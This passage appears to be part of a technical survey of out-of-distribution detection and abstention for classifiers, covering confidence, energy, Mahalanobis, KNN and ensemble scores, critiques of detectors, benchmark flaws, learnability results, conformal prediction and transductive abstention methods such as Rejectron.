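Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a baseline for later methods to beat. The idea is that an unfamiliar input will often match several classes partly and none well, which spreads the probability out. Their digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random noise but was usually even more confident on real digits, so the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 0.90. MSP worked less well for the newspaper-trained program for labelling parts of speech, with an AUROC of 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on weblogs.

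Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps it:

s(x) = log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

The leaf in the three-species example had logits of 4, 1 and 0, which give an energy score of 4.07. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 produce the same 94% confidence, but their energy score is −5.93. If a network tends to give unfamiliar inputs low logits for every class, the energy score can flag the second case, but MSP can't. The largest logit dominates the sum, so a related detector uses that logit alone.

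Using low logits to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on the network reserving high logits for familiar ones. Cross-entropy loss does not directly train it to do this, because the loss stays the same when the same number is subtracted from every logit for an input. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network does it anyway.

### Distance between features

A second family of detectors works with the features z that the network computes just before the logits. The best-known member fits a bell curve to each class and measures how far the new input lies from the nearest one:

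s(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how the features vary within a class. The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to that variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within a class, another has a standard deviation of 1, and the two vary independently. An input 10 units from μ_c along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an input 10 units away along the second has a squared distance of 100.

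In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) tested the method on toy data. It worked when the training points lay along a line but failed when they lay around a wavy circle, because a bell curve fitted to a ring has its peak in the empty middle. It also failed on ten-dimensional data in which one feature always had the same value, so that any input with a different value for that feature was out of distribution.

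A detector based on k nearest neighbours (KNN) scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training example in feature space, so it has to store and search the training features. It makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution.

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared these detectors on a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table gives the AUROC, with FPR@95 in brackets, for wildlife photographs (iNaturalist), close-ups of surfaces (Textures), and images chosen to fool such networks (ImageNet-O).

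| Detector | iNaturalist | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.94 (30%) | 0.85 (50%) | 0.62 (90%) |
| Energy | 0.94 (26%) | 0.89 (39%) | 0.70 (85%) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.43 (100%) | 0.71 (84%) | 0.71 (84%) |
| KNN | 0.95 (26%) | 0.86 (46%) | 0.61 (91%) |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on wildlife images but slightly better than the other methods on ImageNet-O. Wang and colleagues were promoting their own method, which measures how much of an input's feature vector lies in the directions that the classifier's weights use most. Their method had an AUROC of 0.96 on Textures.

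Reported figures can differ a great deal between papers. For MSP on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 70%, while Wang and colleagues report 30%. They may have used different trained weights or different selections of images. An operator can't rely on either number to predict how a new system will perform.

### Disagreement between models

If several networks learn from the same data and then disagree about an input, the data probably didn't settle the answer. An ensemble measures this by averaging its members' predictions. Write p_θ for the prediction of one member, H for entropy, Y for the label and Θ for the choice of member. Then

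H(average of p_θ) = average of H(p_θ) + I(Y; Θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the second, the mutual information between label and ensemble member, is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two cat-dog networks both give 50% to each label on one input. The total uncertainty is one bit, all aleatoric. On another input, one network is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog". The total is again one bit, but it is all epistemic, so a detector based on the second term would flag only this input.

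Li and colleagues object that the ensemble members disagree only about which known label applies. As the training set grows, the weights become better determined and the disagreement shrinks. With unlimited data it would vanish, even for inputs that fit none of the known labels. They tested a last layer with a Laplace approximation, which classified photographs as airplanes, dogs or trucks using features from an ImageNet network. With more training data, it got worse at detecting other classes, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

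The objection is sound for that last layer, where enough data fix the weights, but it is less convincing for whole networks. In Young's example of the hidden coin toss, unlimited examples of one kind of input left a full bit of epistemic uncertainty about the other kind. Similarly, a large network may have many settings of its weights that give the same predictions for every cat and dog but different predictions for airplanes. An ensemble can detect an airplane from these differences if its members learn different settings, but training doesn't ensure that they do.

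### Training on examples from outside

Hein and colleagues penalized high confidence on noise during training. Outlier exposure does the same with real inputs from another dataset. The loss is

L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[CE(f(x′), u)]

where CE is cross-entropy, u is an even split over the known classes, and α sets the weight of the outside examples x′. The logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the leaf give an outlier loss of 2.40. The lowest possible value, which requires a third for each species, is 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network toward doubt about leaves, and engineers hope that the doubt extends to other things outside its classes.

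Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, using pictures from Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. Detection improved on most sets of images from unknown classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

The network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell alongside this gain, and it fell by more than 10% under covariate shift, where photographs of the same ten classes were blurred, noisy or from a different source. Having learned to treat many kinds of unfamiliar-looking pictures as outliers, the network apparently treated some of these the same way. The experiment used one architecture and one source of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems, but a designer should check for it.

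Adding an "other" class to the known ones seems more direct, since the network can then label an input as foreign. Li and colleagues call it the most natural repair and tested it on a small case. They trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other", because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. So an "other" class works when designers can foresee what kinds of foreign input will appear. A stream survey could use one for leaves and trash, but it might miss unlisted insects, which look more like the listed ones than like leaves.

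### Density models

Softmax leaves out p(x), so a natural thought is to estimate it separately, with a model of what familiar inputs look like, and flag any input with a low density. Bayes' rule shows what this omits:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] · [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

The density model supplies only p(x | ID). Whether a low value is suspicious also depends on how readily other sources produce that input.

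Li and colleagues show with a small example that a better density model can be a worse detector. The inputs are single numbers. Familiar ones follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with exactly the right curve for the familiar numbers flags those far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model whose curve is centred on −10 fits the familiar numbers very badly, but its AUROC is 0.92 because it flags large numbers without mistakenly flagging very negative ones.

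Fine detail can also make a density model's scores misleading. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, with as many dogs as cats overall. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds exactly will assign a typical dog a likelihood 100 times lower than a typical cat's, although both are well represented in the training set. Modelling only "dog" and "cat" would fix this, but the right level of detail depends on what the user wants to count as outside the distribution.

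In high dimensions, the point with the highest probability density can be unlike almost every sample. With 100 independent features that each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where every feature is exactly average, but almost all samples lie about 10 units from that point, because √100 = 10. A detector that checks density would accept the all-average input, as would one that checks the mean of the 100 values, but one that checks distance from the centre would flag it as unusually close. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice between such tests is partly arbitrary.

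Their experiments with image models agree with the small examples. Density models that fitted celebrity photographs better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. An image generator trained on ImageNet could often restore noisy pictures from Textures, a dataset it had never seen, so its restoration error was almost useless for detecting them. The same error worked reasonably well for detecting iNaturalist images.

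Meinke and Hein's method avoids part of the problem because it models p(x | ID) and also uses a sample of outside images to model p(x | OOD).

### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Many researchers assume that a more accurate classifier will also be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Earlier tests compared networks of different designs and sizes, so they could not isolate the effect of accuracy. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the design and training data fixed. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 models, which were trained on ImageNet by different methods. The eight out-of-distribution datasets ranged from objects that closely resemble ImageNet classes to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

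AUROC tended to rise with accuracy among networks up to 76.19% accurate, the level of the standard version (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was −0.08, and over all 56 networks it was 0.04. Because −0.08 is nearly flat, a more cautious reading than the paper's "rise followed by a decline" is that accuracy no longer predicts AUROC once a network is as accurate as the standard one. Most of the less accurate networks had been through adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to small malicious changes to its inputs, so the rise may partly reflect that technique.

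Li and colleagues found a similar change in a survey of 54 ImageNet networks with nine kinds of architecture. For MSP, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more among networks of similar accuracy. They still conclude that better accuracy generally helps. That may be true when the improvement comes from a stronger architecture or more data, whereas Krumpl and colleagues varied only the training method.

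Some training methods that raise accuracy also disturb the signals that detectors use. MixUp blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes a patch of one into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Performance fell most for detectors that rescale or clip strong activations. Many of these detectors performed best on the standard ResNet-50, on which they were probably developed.

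The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the choice of either one alone. A detector's published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a network with different training. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or running a fresh test on the network. Their tests were somewhat generous because they tuned the adjustable detectors on a sample that included OOD images. The study covers one architecture, though a preliminary check on vision transformers produced results consistent with its main findings.

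### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than the choice of detector. They describe the whole practice of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar classes as misspecified. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for features that separate its own classes.
2. A detector attached to the classifier receives the input only as those features, or as logits computed from them.
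3. An input from an unknown class can have features close to those of a known class, and can produce a confident label. A familiar input can have unusual features or an uncertain label.
4. Neither distance between features nor uncertainty about the label therefore shows whether an input is foreign.

If this is right, some errors will remain whatever formula turns the features or logits into a score.

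To support the third premise, the critics trained an 18-layer network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the three known classes, but the dogs' features lay almost entirely among those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The test favours the critics because it uses only three classes, one of which looks like a dog, but it shows that the failure can happen.

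To measure how much information the features of larger networks contain, researchers trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, on features from both ImageNet and a given out-of-distribution (OOD) set, with labels showing which was which. No real detector has such labels. Even the oracle made errors on the hardest sets, because some OOD images had features it could not distinguish from those of ImageNet images.

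Real detectors did worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features caused much of the gap. Only some directions in feature space separate a given OOD set from ImageNet, and the rest add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the best directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one OOD set made it harder to detect others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of OOD inputs will appear.

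*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict numerical properties of materials, shows both failures in another field. It compares ordinary detectors with a linear probe that, like the oracle, learns from labelled examples from inside and outside the training distribution. On two of five tasks, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector, so the features contained some information that the detectors missed. On the other three, the probe scored about 0.50, which suggests that the features contained nothing a linear test could use.

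Scores based on logits can mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and networks are less certain about these photographs even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues tested whether such scores could separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures whose classes don't overlap in meaning with ImageNet's, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about unfamiliar images from the "striped" category of the Textures dataset as about familiar photographs, and every logit-based detector performed at roughly chance on that category.

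MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and three OOD sets. The largest-logit, energy and entropy scores also averaged more than 60%. The base-rate example used a rate this high, and only about 7% of its flags were correct. Summing the MSP and Mahalanobis scores helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other sets.

These results support the argument's premises better than its conclusion. Distance and uncertainty are only indirect signs of unfamiliarity, but they can still be useful, and most of the detectors above do much better than chance on ordinary test sets. The "irreducible" errors are irreducible only for a linear test on the last layer's features. A curved boundary might separate some of the overlapping images, and earlier layers might retain differences that the last layer has lost. The argument does show that good performance on one kind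 of unfamiliar input doesn't guarantee good performance on another.

### What pretraining changes

One objection to the first premise is that many current networks are trained on a large and varied collection of images before they are trained on their final classes. This earlier training can teach a network to distinguish dogs from cats, even if its final task involves only cats.

Li and colleagues agree that this helps. They tested twelve networks, up to a very large vision transformer (ViT-G/14 DINOv2) trained on unlabeled internet-scale data. Even with this network's features, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points below perfect, and the best practical detector scored well below the oracle.

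That result can also be read in pretraining's favour, because an oracle with an AUROC near 0.95 means that the features contain most of what a detector needs. The larger problem for such a network is identifying which features matter for an input that nobody has described in advance. Pretraining therefore addresses the first half of the critique better than the second.

Some gains from pretraining arise because the pretraining data include the test classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection, showed a sharp jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, whose pictures come from ImageNet-21K, with hardly any change in accuracy. This overlap inflates the benchmark score, but earlier training on the kinds of input that turn up in use could be a real advantage. Web images used for pretraining include many leaves and selfies but probably few laboratory photographs of an obscure stonefly,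 so pretraining may help less with those.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Detectors could also score poorly because the test sets are flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) summarizes work by Bitterwolf and co-workers, who found that widely used OOD sets for ImageNet contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. In some sets, more than half the images had such objects. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the test counts it as an error.

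Balachandran found a different fault while checking a detector on scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance. The benchmark treated memos as the unfamiliar class, but the network had been trained on memos and the detector's reference examples of familiar inputs included them, so the detector was right to accept them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC on memos rose to 0.911.

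A bad benchmark can make a working detector appear to fail badly, but this doesn't show that bad benchmarks explain the results of Li and colleagues. Balachandran developed a test for this kind of leak and applied it to 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The test flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the real difficulty of that pair. ImageNet-OOD, the hardest set in the critique, was built to exclude overlapping classes.

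The corrected results are largely consistent with those of Li and colleagues, whose paper Balachandran discusses directly. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with labelled out-of-distribution examples reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The gap was smaller for memos, where simple distance measures reached 0.92 to 0.94 against 0.985 with labels, than for online discussions of Mac hardware, where detectors without labels reached 0.51 to 0.60 against 0.88. Balachandran's paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and mainly concerns a particular type of detector, so it adds moderate support to the critique.

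### Catching only the inputs the model gets wrong

A deployed system may not need to know whether an input came from the training distribution. Accepting an input from outside it does no harm if the system's answer is right, and a wrong answer is still a problem when the input is familiar. On this view, a detector should be judged by how well it finds the system's errors.

The distinction matters in one of the critique's own tests, where Li and colleagues used a language model that judges whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another. They counted sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, as OOD. Logit-based detectors accepted 95% to 96% of these pairs at the FPR@95 threshold. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is a covariate shift, and the model may have judged many of the pairs correctly, in which case the detectors should accept them.

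*MOOD* offers some evidence that detectors work better where they are most needed. Their AUROC tended to be higher in settings where the network's errors on unfamiliar materials were largest relative to its errors on familiar ones.

The reply is weaker when an input belongs to a class that was not in the training data. Any label the classifier gives that input is wrong, so a detector that lets it through has missed both an OOD input and an error, as with the dog classified as a cat.

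Detecting a classifier's errors and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can also require different scores. Krumpl and colleagues tested three detectors on both tasks. The third, GRAM, uses feature statistics from shallow to deep layers. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the 56 networks and the four types of OOD data.

| Detector | Wrong vs right answers on familiar images | OOD vs familiar images classified correctly | OOD vs familiar images classified wrongly |
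|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

MSP is good at finding errors, but it confuses misclassified familiar images with foreign ones, as Li and colleagues would predict. GRAM separates foreign images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the network classified the familiar ones correctly, but it is useless for finding errors among the familiar ones. This counts against the claim that detectors attached to a classifier only measure something other than unfamiliarity. GRAM uses layers that the critique's oracle did not, and its score seems to measure unfamiliarity with little effect from label uncertainty. However, the averages include easy cases such as handwritten digits, so they don't show that GRAM could tell a dog from a cat in the three-class network.

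*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection were generally worse at finding errors, which fits GRAM's result. An operator who wants to detect both OOD inputs and errors may need a separate score for each.

The relative importance of detecting ordinary errors and detecting OOD inputs depends on the mix of inputs. The standard ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet photographs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, it makes about 2,357 errors on the familiar inputs and 100 on the OOD ones, so detecting ordinary errors matters far more. If most specimens in a stream belonged to unlisted species, most errors would come from OOD inputs. A score like MSP would then leave many of these specimens in the tally under the wrong names when their features resembled those of a listed insect.

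## What can be guaranteed when test data differ from training data

The out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors in the previous section do well on some test sets, but a good score on one doesn't limit how badly a detector can do on another. A guarantee is a proven limit on errors that also covers untested inputs. Such guarantees exist, but each depends on an assumption about how future inputs relate to the training data.

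### Why no detector works for every source

Suppose a detector uses only an insect's colour, and half the listed insects are brown and half are green. The unlisted insects are all brown at one stream and all green at another. A detector that scores brown insects as more likely to be unlisted has an AUROC of 0.75 at the first stream, because a brown unlisted insect outranks the green half of the listed insects and ties with the brown half. Its AUROC at the second stream is 0.25. A detector that ignores colour has an AUROC of 0.5 at both.

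Any detector's AUROCs on the two streams add up to 1, so no detector can beat chance on both. More photographs of listed insects wouldn't help, because they would look the same whichever stream came next.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, proves general theorems about this kind of problem. The theorems concern collections of possible pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) sources. Detection is learnable for a collection if a single algorithm, trained only on ID examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every pair in the collection as the number of examples grows. If the collection contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases.

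The colour example depends on overlap, since a brown insect could be listed or unlisted. Even if a better camera revealed differences that separated the two groups completely, this would not be enough in general. After any finite number of training examples, an input unlike all of them could be a rare member of a familiar class or a member of a foreign one, and the training data would be the same in either case.

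Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited flexibility. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to detectors without that limit. If a share α of inputs is OOD, then for every learning method there is some pair of non-overlapping sources on which its expected error rate is at least α(1 − α). With 10% OOD inputs, this minimum is 9%, barely below the 10% error rate from accepting every input.

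Fang and colleagues show that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions, so the result has little practical use.

These worst-case results rule out a detector that works for every source, but an engineer who knows something about the likely sources may still be able to build a good one.

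### Assumptions that make detection learnable

One helpful assumption is that every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. A detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two senses in which this detector is learnable. Under uniform learnability, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough for a given error rate. Under non-uniform learnability, some finite number is enough, but it depends on the unknown distribution, and no upper limit holds for all distributions. The gap alone guarantees only non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability also requires a known limit on how far apart familiar inputs can be.

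Even then, the number can be very large. A ball of radius 0.1 in ten dimensions has a volume of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so covering a cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 3.9 billion balls. Image features typically have hundreds of dimensions, although real data may occupy only a small part of that space.

The two sources don't need a gap between them if they don't overlap and the density of OOD inputs is smooth. A smooth density can't rise abruptly, so few OOD inputs can lie very close to a familiar one, and small balls around familiar inputs still work.

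A third assumption is that the familiar region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar. The detector can then accept the smallest convex region that contains the training examples. This can fail even in two dimensions. If 99% of familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle and 1% lie inside it, the accepted region is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it covers at most about 1% of future familiar inputs, however many examples the detector has. Ruling out such concentrations on the edge restores non-uniform learnability.

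Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these. That is plausible, but an engineer still has to check whether the property holds in the features the detector uses. It did not hold in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats, with no gap between them that a detector could use.

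### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed starting in the late 1990s, returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a probability the designer chooses.

Suppose the designer will tolerate a 10% error rate and has 99 labelled calibration examples that played no part in training. Each example gets a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means the model considered the correct label unlikely. The designer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off q. For a new input x, the system returns every label whose score is at or below q:

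C(x) = {k : 1 − pₖ(x) ≤ q}

The guarantee is that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 90%

This follows from ranking the new input's score for its correct label together with the 99 calibration scores. If the new input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the correct label whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time. (Ties can only raise this figure.) With n calibration examples and a target error rate of ε, the cut-off is the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate. A poor model still meets the target, but returns larger sets.

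If the cut-off is 0.8, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 20%. For "O bir doktor", with "he" at 70% and "she" at 30%, it returns both pronouns, which is sensible because the sentence is ambiguous. For the leaf that the three-species model called species A with 94% confidence, it returns only species A, which is wrong.

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. A shift breaks it, because the new score may tend to be higher than the calibration scores. If a fifth of the insects in a new sample are unlisted, coverage falls from 90% to about 72%, as accuracy did in the earlier calibration example.

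In general, the loss is limited by the total variation distance between the old distribution P and the new one Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If this distance, measured over inputs and labels together, is 0.2, a 90% guarantee can fall to 70% at worst. Designers can sometimes restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. To do this, they need to know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and the relationship between inputs and labels must not have changed.

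Even without a shift, the 90% is an average, so a small group can have a much higher error rate. The same is true of Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound.

### One rule for both reasons to abstain

A system may need to abstain because the label is uncertain or because the input is foreign. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best way to combine the two. Let c_in be the cost of rejecting a familiar input and c_out the cost of accepting an OOD one. Misclassifying a familiar input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. The optimal system rejects x if

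(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)) + c_out · p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) > c_in

where pₖ(x) is the true probability of label k for a familiar input. The first term grows with uncertainty about the label. The second grows as the input becomes likelier under the outside distribution than under the familiar one. The table applies the rule to four invented inputs to a cat-dog classifier, with c_in and c_out both equal to 0.1.

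| Input | Top probability | p(x \| OOD) / p(x \| ID) | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 99% | 0.1 | 0.018 | Answer |
| Blurred cat or dog | 50% | 0.1 | 0.410 | Reject |
| Airplane | 99% | 5 | 0.508 | Reject |
| Unusual-looking cat | 92% | 0.5 | 0.114 | Reject |

The system rejects the unusual cat because the two terms add up to more than 0.1, although neither term exceeds 0.1 alone. A system with separate thresholds for uncertainty and unfamiliarity could miss such a case. Setting c_out to zero turns the formula into Chow's rule, and setting c_in + c_out to 1 leaves only the comparison of densities.

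Confidence alone can be useless for detecting species that are not on a classifier's list. Suppose that, for one photograph, three listed species each have a probability of 30% and an unlisted species has 10%. For another photograph, the listed species have 10% each and the unlisted species has 70%. A perfect classifier for the three listed species gives each of them a probability of one third in both cases, so no confidence threshold could separate the two photographs.

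Since nobody knows the true quantities in the formula, Narasimhan and colleagues plug in estimates. The largest softmax probability can stand in for the true one, and the reciprocal of an OOD score ŝ(x) can stand in for the density ratio:

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − maxₖ p̂ₖ(x)) + c_out / ŝ(x) > c_in

The extra loss compared with the optimal rule is provably at most a fixed multiple of the errors in the two estimates. The guarantee therefore depends on a good estimate of the density ratio, and ID data alone can't show whether an estimate is good. In the colour example, the correct ratio for a brown insect is 2 at the first stream and 0 at the second.

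A second version of the method learns the ratio from a "wild" sample that mixes familiar and OOD inputs, such as those a deployed system receives. If a share π of the sample is familiar, then

p(x | wild) / p(x | ID) = π + (1 − π) · p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A network trained to separate the wild sample from the training data can estimate the left side. On inputs that could only be familiar, the last term is zero and the left side equals π, so a few such inputs are enough to estimate π. The designer can then solve for the ratio. For example, if π is 0.9 and the left side is 1.4, the ratio is 5.

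In experiments, the plug-in rule's performance depended heavily on the OOD score. Narasimhan and colleagues measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better and the risk includes accepted OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-100 classifier with house numbers as OOD inputs, the plug-in rule with one OOD score reduced the area from 0.318 for confidence alone to 0.204. With the same score and pictures of textures as OOD inputs, the area rose from 0.350 to 0.461. On ImageNet, this version did better than confidence alone on five of eight OOD sets, but a version with a different score did worse on all eight. The formula is optimal only when its inputs are correct, and with a poor OOD score it can do worse than confidence alone.

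### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Another way to learn about the new distribution is to look at the test inputs. A transductive learner receives them, without labels, before it decides which ones to answer. A stream survey could work this way because the laboratory can photograph a whole sample before anyone needs the tally.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, gave the first such guarantee for arbitrary test data. They consider a yes-or-no question and assume that the correct answers follow some rule in a known class. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

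1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that h still answers.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no such rule remains.

The guarantee holds because the correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many of the inputs it still answered, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs, so the search in step 2 would not have ended.

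The bounds depend on the class's VC dimension d, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that label points on a line "yes" between a and b and "no" elsewhere have a VC dimension of 2. They can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no".

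With n labelled examples and n test inputs, Rejectron's error rate on the new distribution and its abstention rate on the old one are each, with high probability, at most about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 2 and n = 100,000, the full formula limits errors to 8.9% and abstentions to 4.5%, with 95% probability. No fixed limit can apply to abstention on the new distribution, because the right response to a batch made up entirely of foreign inputs may be to abstain on all of them. The abstention rate there is at most the rate on the old distribution plus TV(P, Q), the total variation distance between the two distributions.

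Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign abstention a fixed cost c, as Chow did, with errors costing 1. Abstaining wherever the training data leave the label open would be too cautious, since it can mean abstaining on every test input even when nothing has shifted. Their algorithm instead considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses its abstentions to minimize the cost under the worst of them. The expected cost per test input satisfies

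cost ≤ c · TV(P, Q) + 2d · log₂(3n) / n

The first term is roughly the loss from abstaining on exactly the test inputs that have no counterpart in the training data, if the classifier were told which ones they are. The second is the usual loss from learning from limited data. With c = 0.1, a distance of 0.2 and d = 10, the bound is 5.0% for 10,000 examples and 2.4% for 100,000. It stays above 2% however large n becomes, because more examples from the training distribution don't reduce the first term.

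Processing the whole batch together also helps against an adversary. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can submit it thousands of times, and a filter that classifies each image separately will be wrong every time. An algorithm that processes the batch together can detect the suspicious cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a simple version of such an algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. Its answers were accurate, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

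These results assume that one rule from the known class gives the correct answer in both training and use. A leaf need not violate this assumption, because the correct answer to "Is this species A?" for a leaf is no. "O bir doktor" violates it, because the same sentence can refer to a man or a woman. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse the case where even the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs. In that case, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is about 10% when η is 1%.

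The class also has to be simple relative to the amount of data. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so with 100,000 examples either formula would give a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

### Saying "I don't know" one input at a time

Many systems must respond to each input as it arrives. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed a standard for such systems called "knows what it knows". For each input, the learner must either make a prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct answer. With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate, and it may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The inputs can come in any order and need not resemble earlier ones.

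Suppose a machine shuts down above some temperature, and the limit is a whole number of degrees from 61 to 70. The learner starts with ten candidate rules, one for each possible limit. If all the remaining rules agree about a temperature, it gives their shared prediction. If they disagree, it says "I don't know" and is then told the correct answer, which eliminates at least one rule. It can therefore say "I don't know" at most nine times, and it never makes a wrong prediction.

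The method fails if the limit could be any number. Once the learner knows that the machine runs at 65 degrees and shuts down at 66, somebody can ask about 65.5, and then keep asking about temperatures in the remaining gap forever. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line cannot be learned in such demanding settings. The guarantee also requires the true rule to be among the candidates. If the real limit is 75 degrees and no candidate rule has that limit, the remaining rules can all give the same wrong answer.

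A conservative classifier relies on a forecast of future inputs instead. Suppose that using the classifier costs at most 1 on average over the training distribution, while aborting, for instance by asking a person, costs k. An average of 1 is compatible with a cost of 100 on a type of input that makes up 1% of the training data. If the forecast gives that type a 10% chance of coming next, it alone could add 10 to the expected cost. To keep the worst-case cost of using the classifier at or below a chosen limit d, the system uses it on input x only with probability

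π(x) = min(1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x))

With d = 2, this is 20% for the type just described. It is always zero for inputs that could not have occurred in training. The designer chooses d to minimize the total worst-case loss, which is d plus k times the expected rate of aborting.

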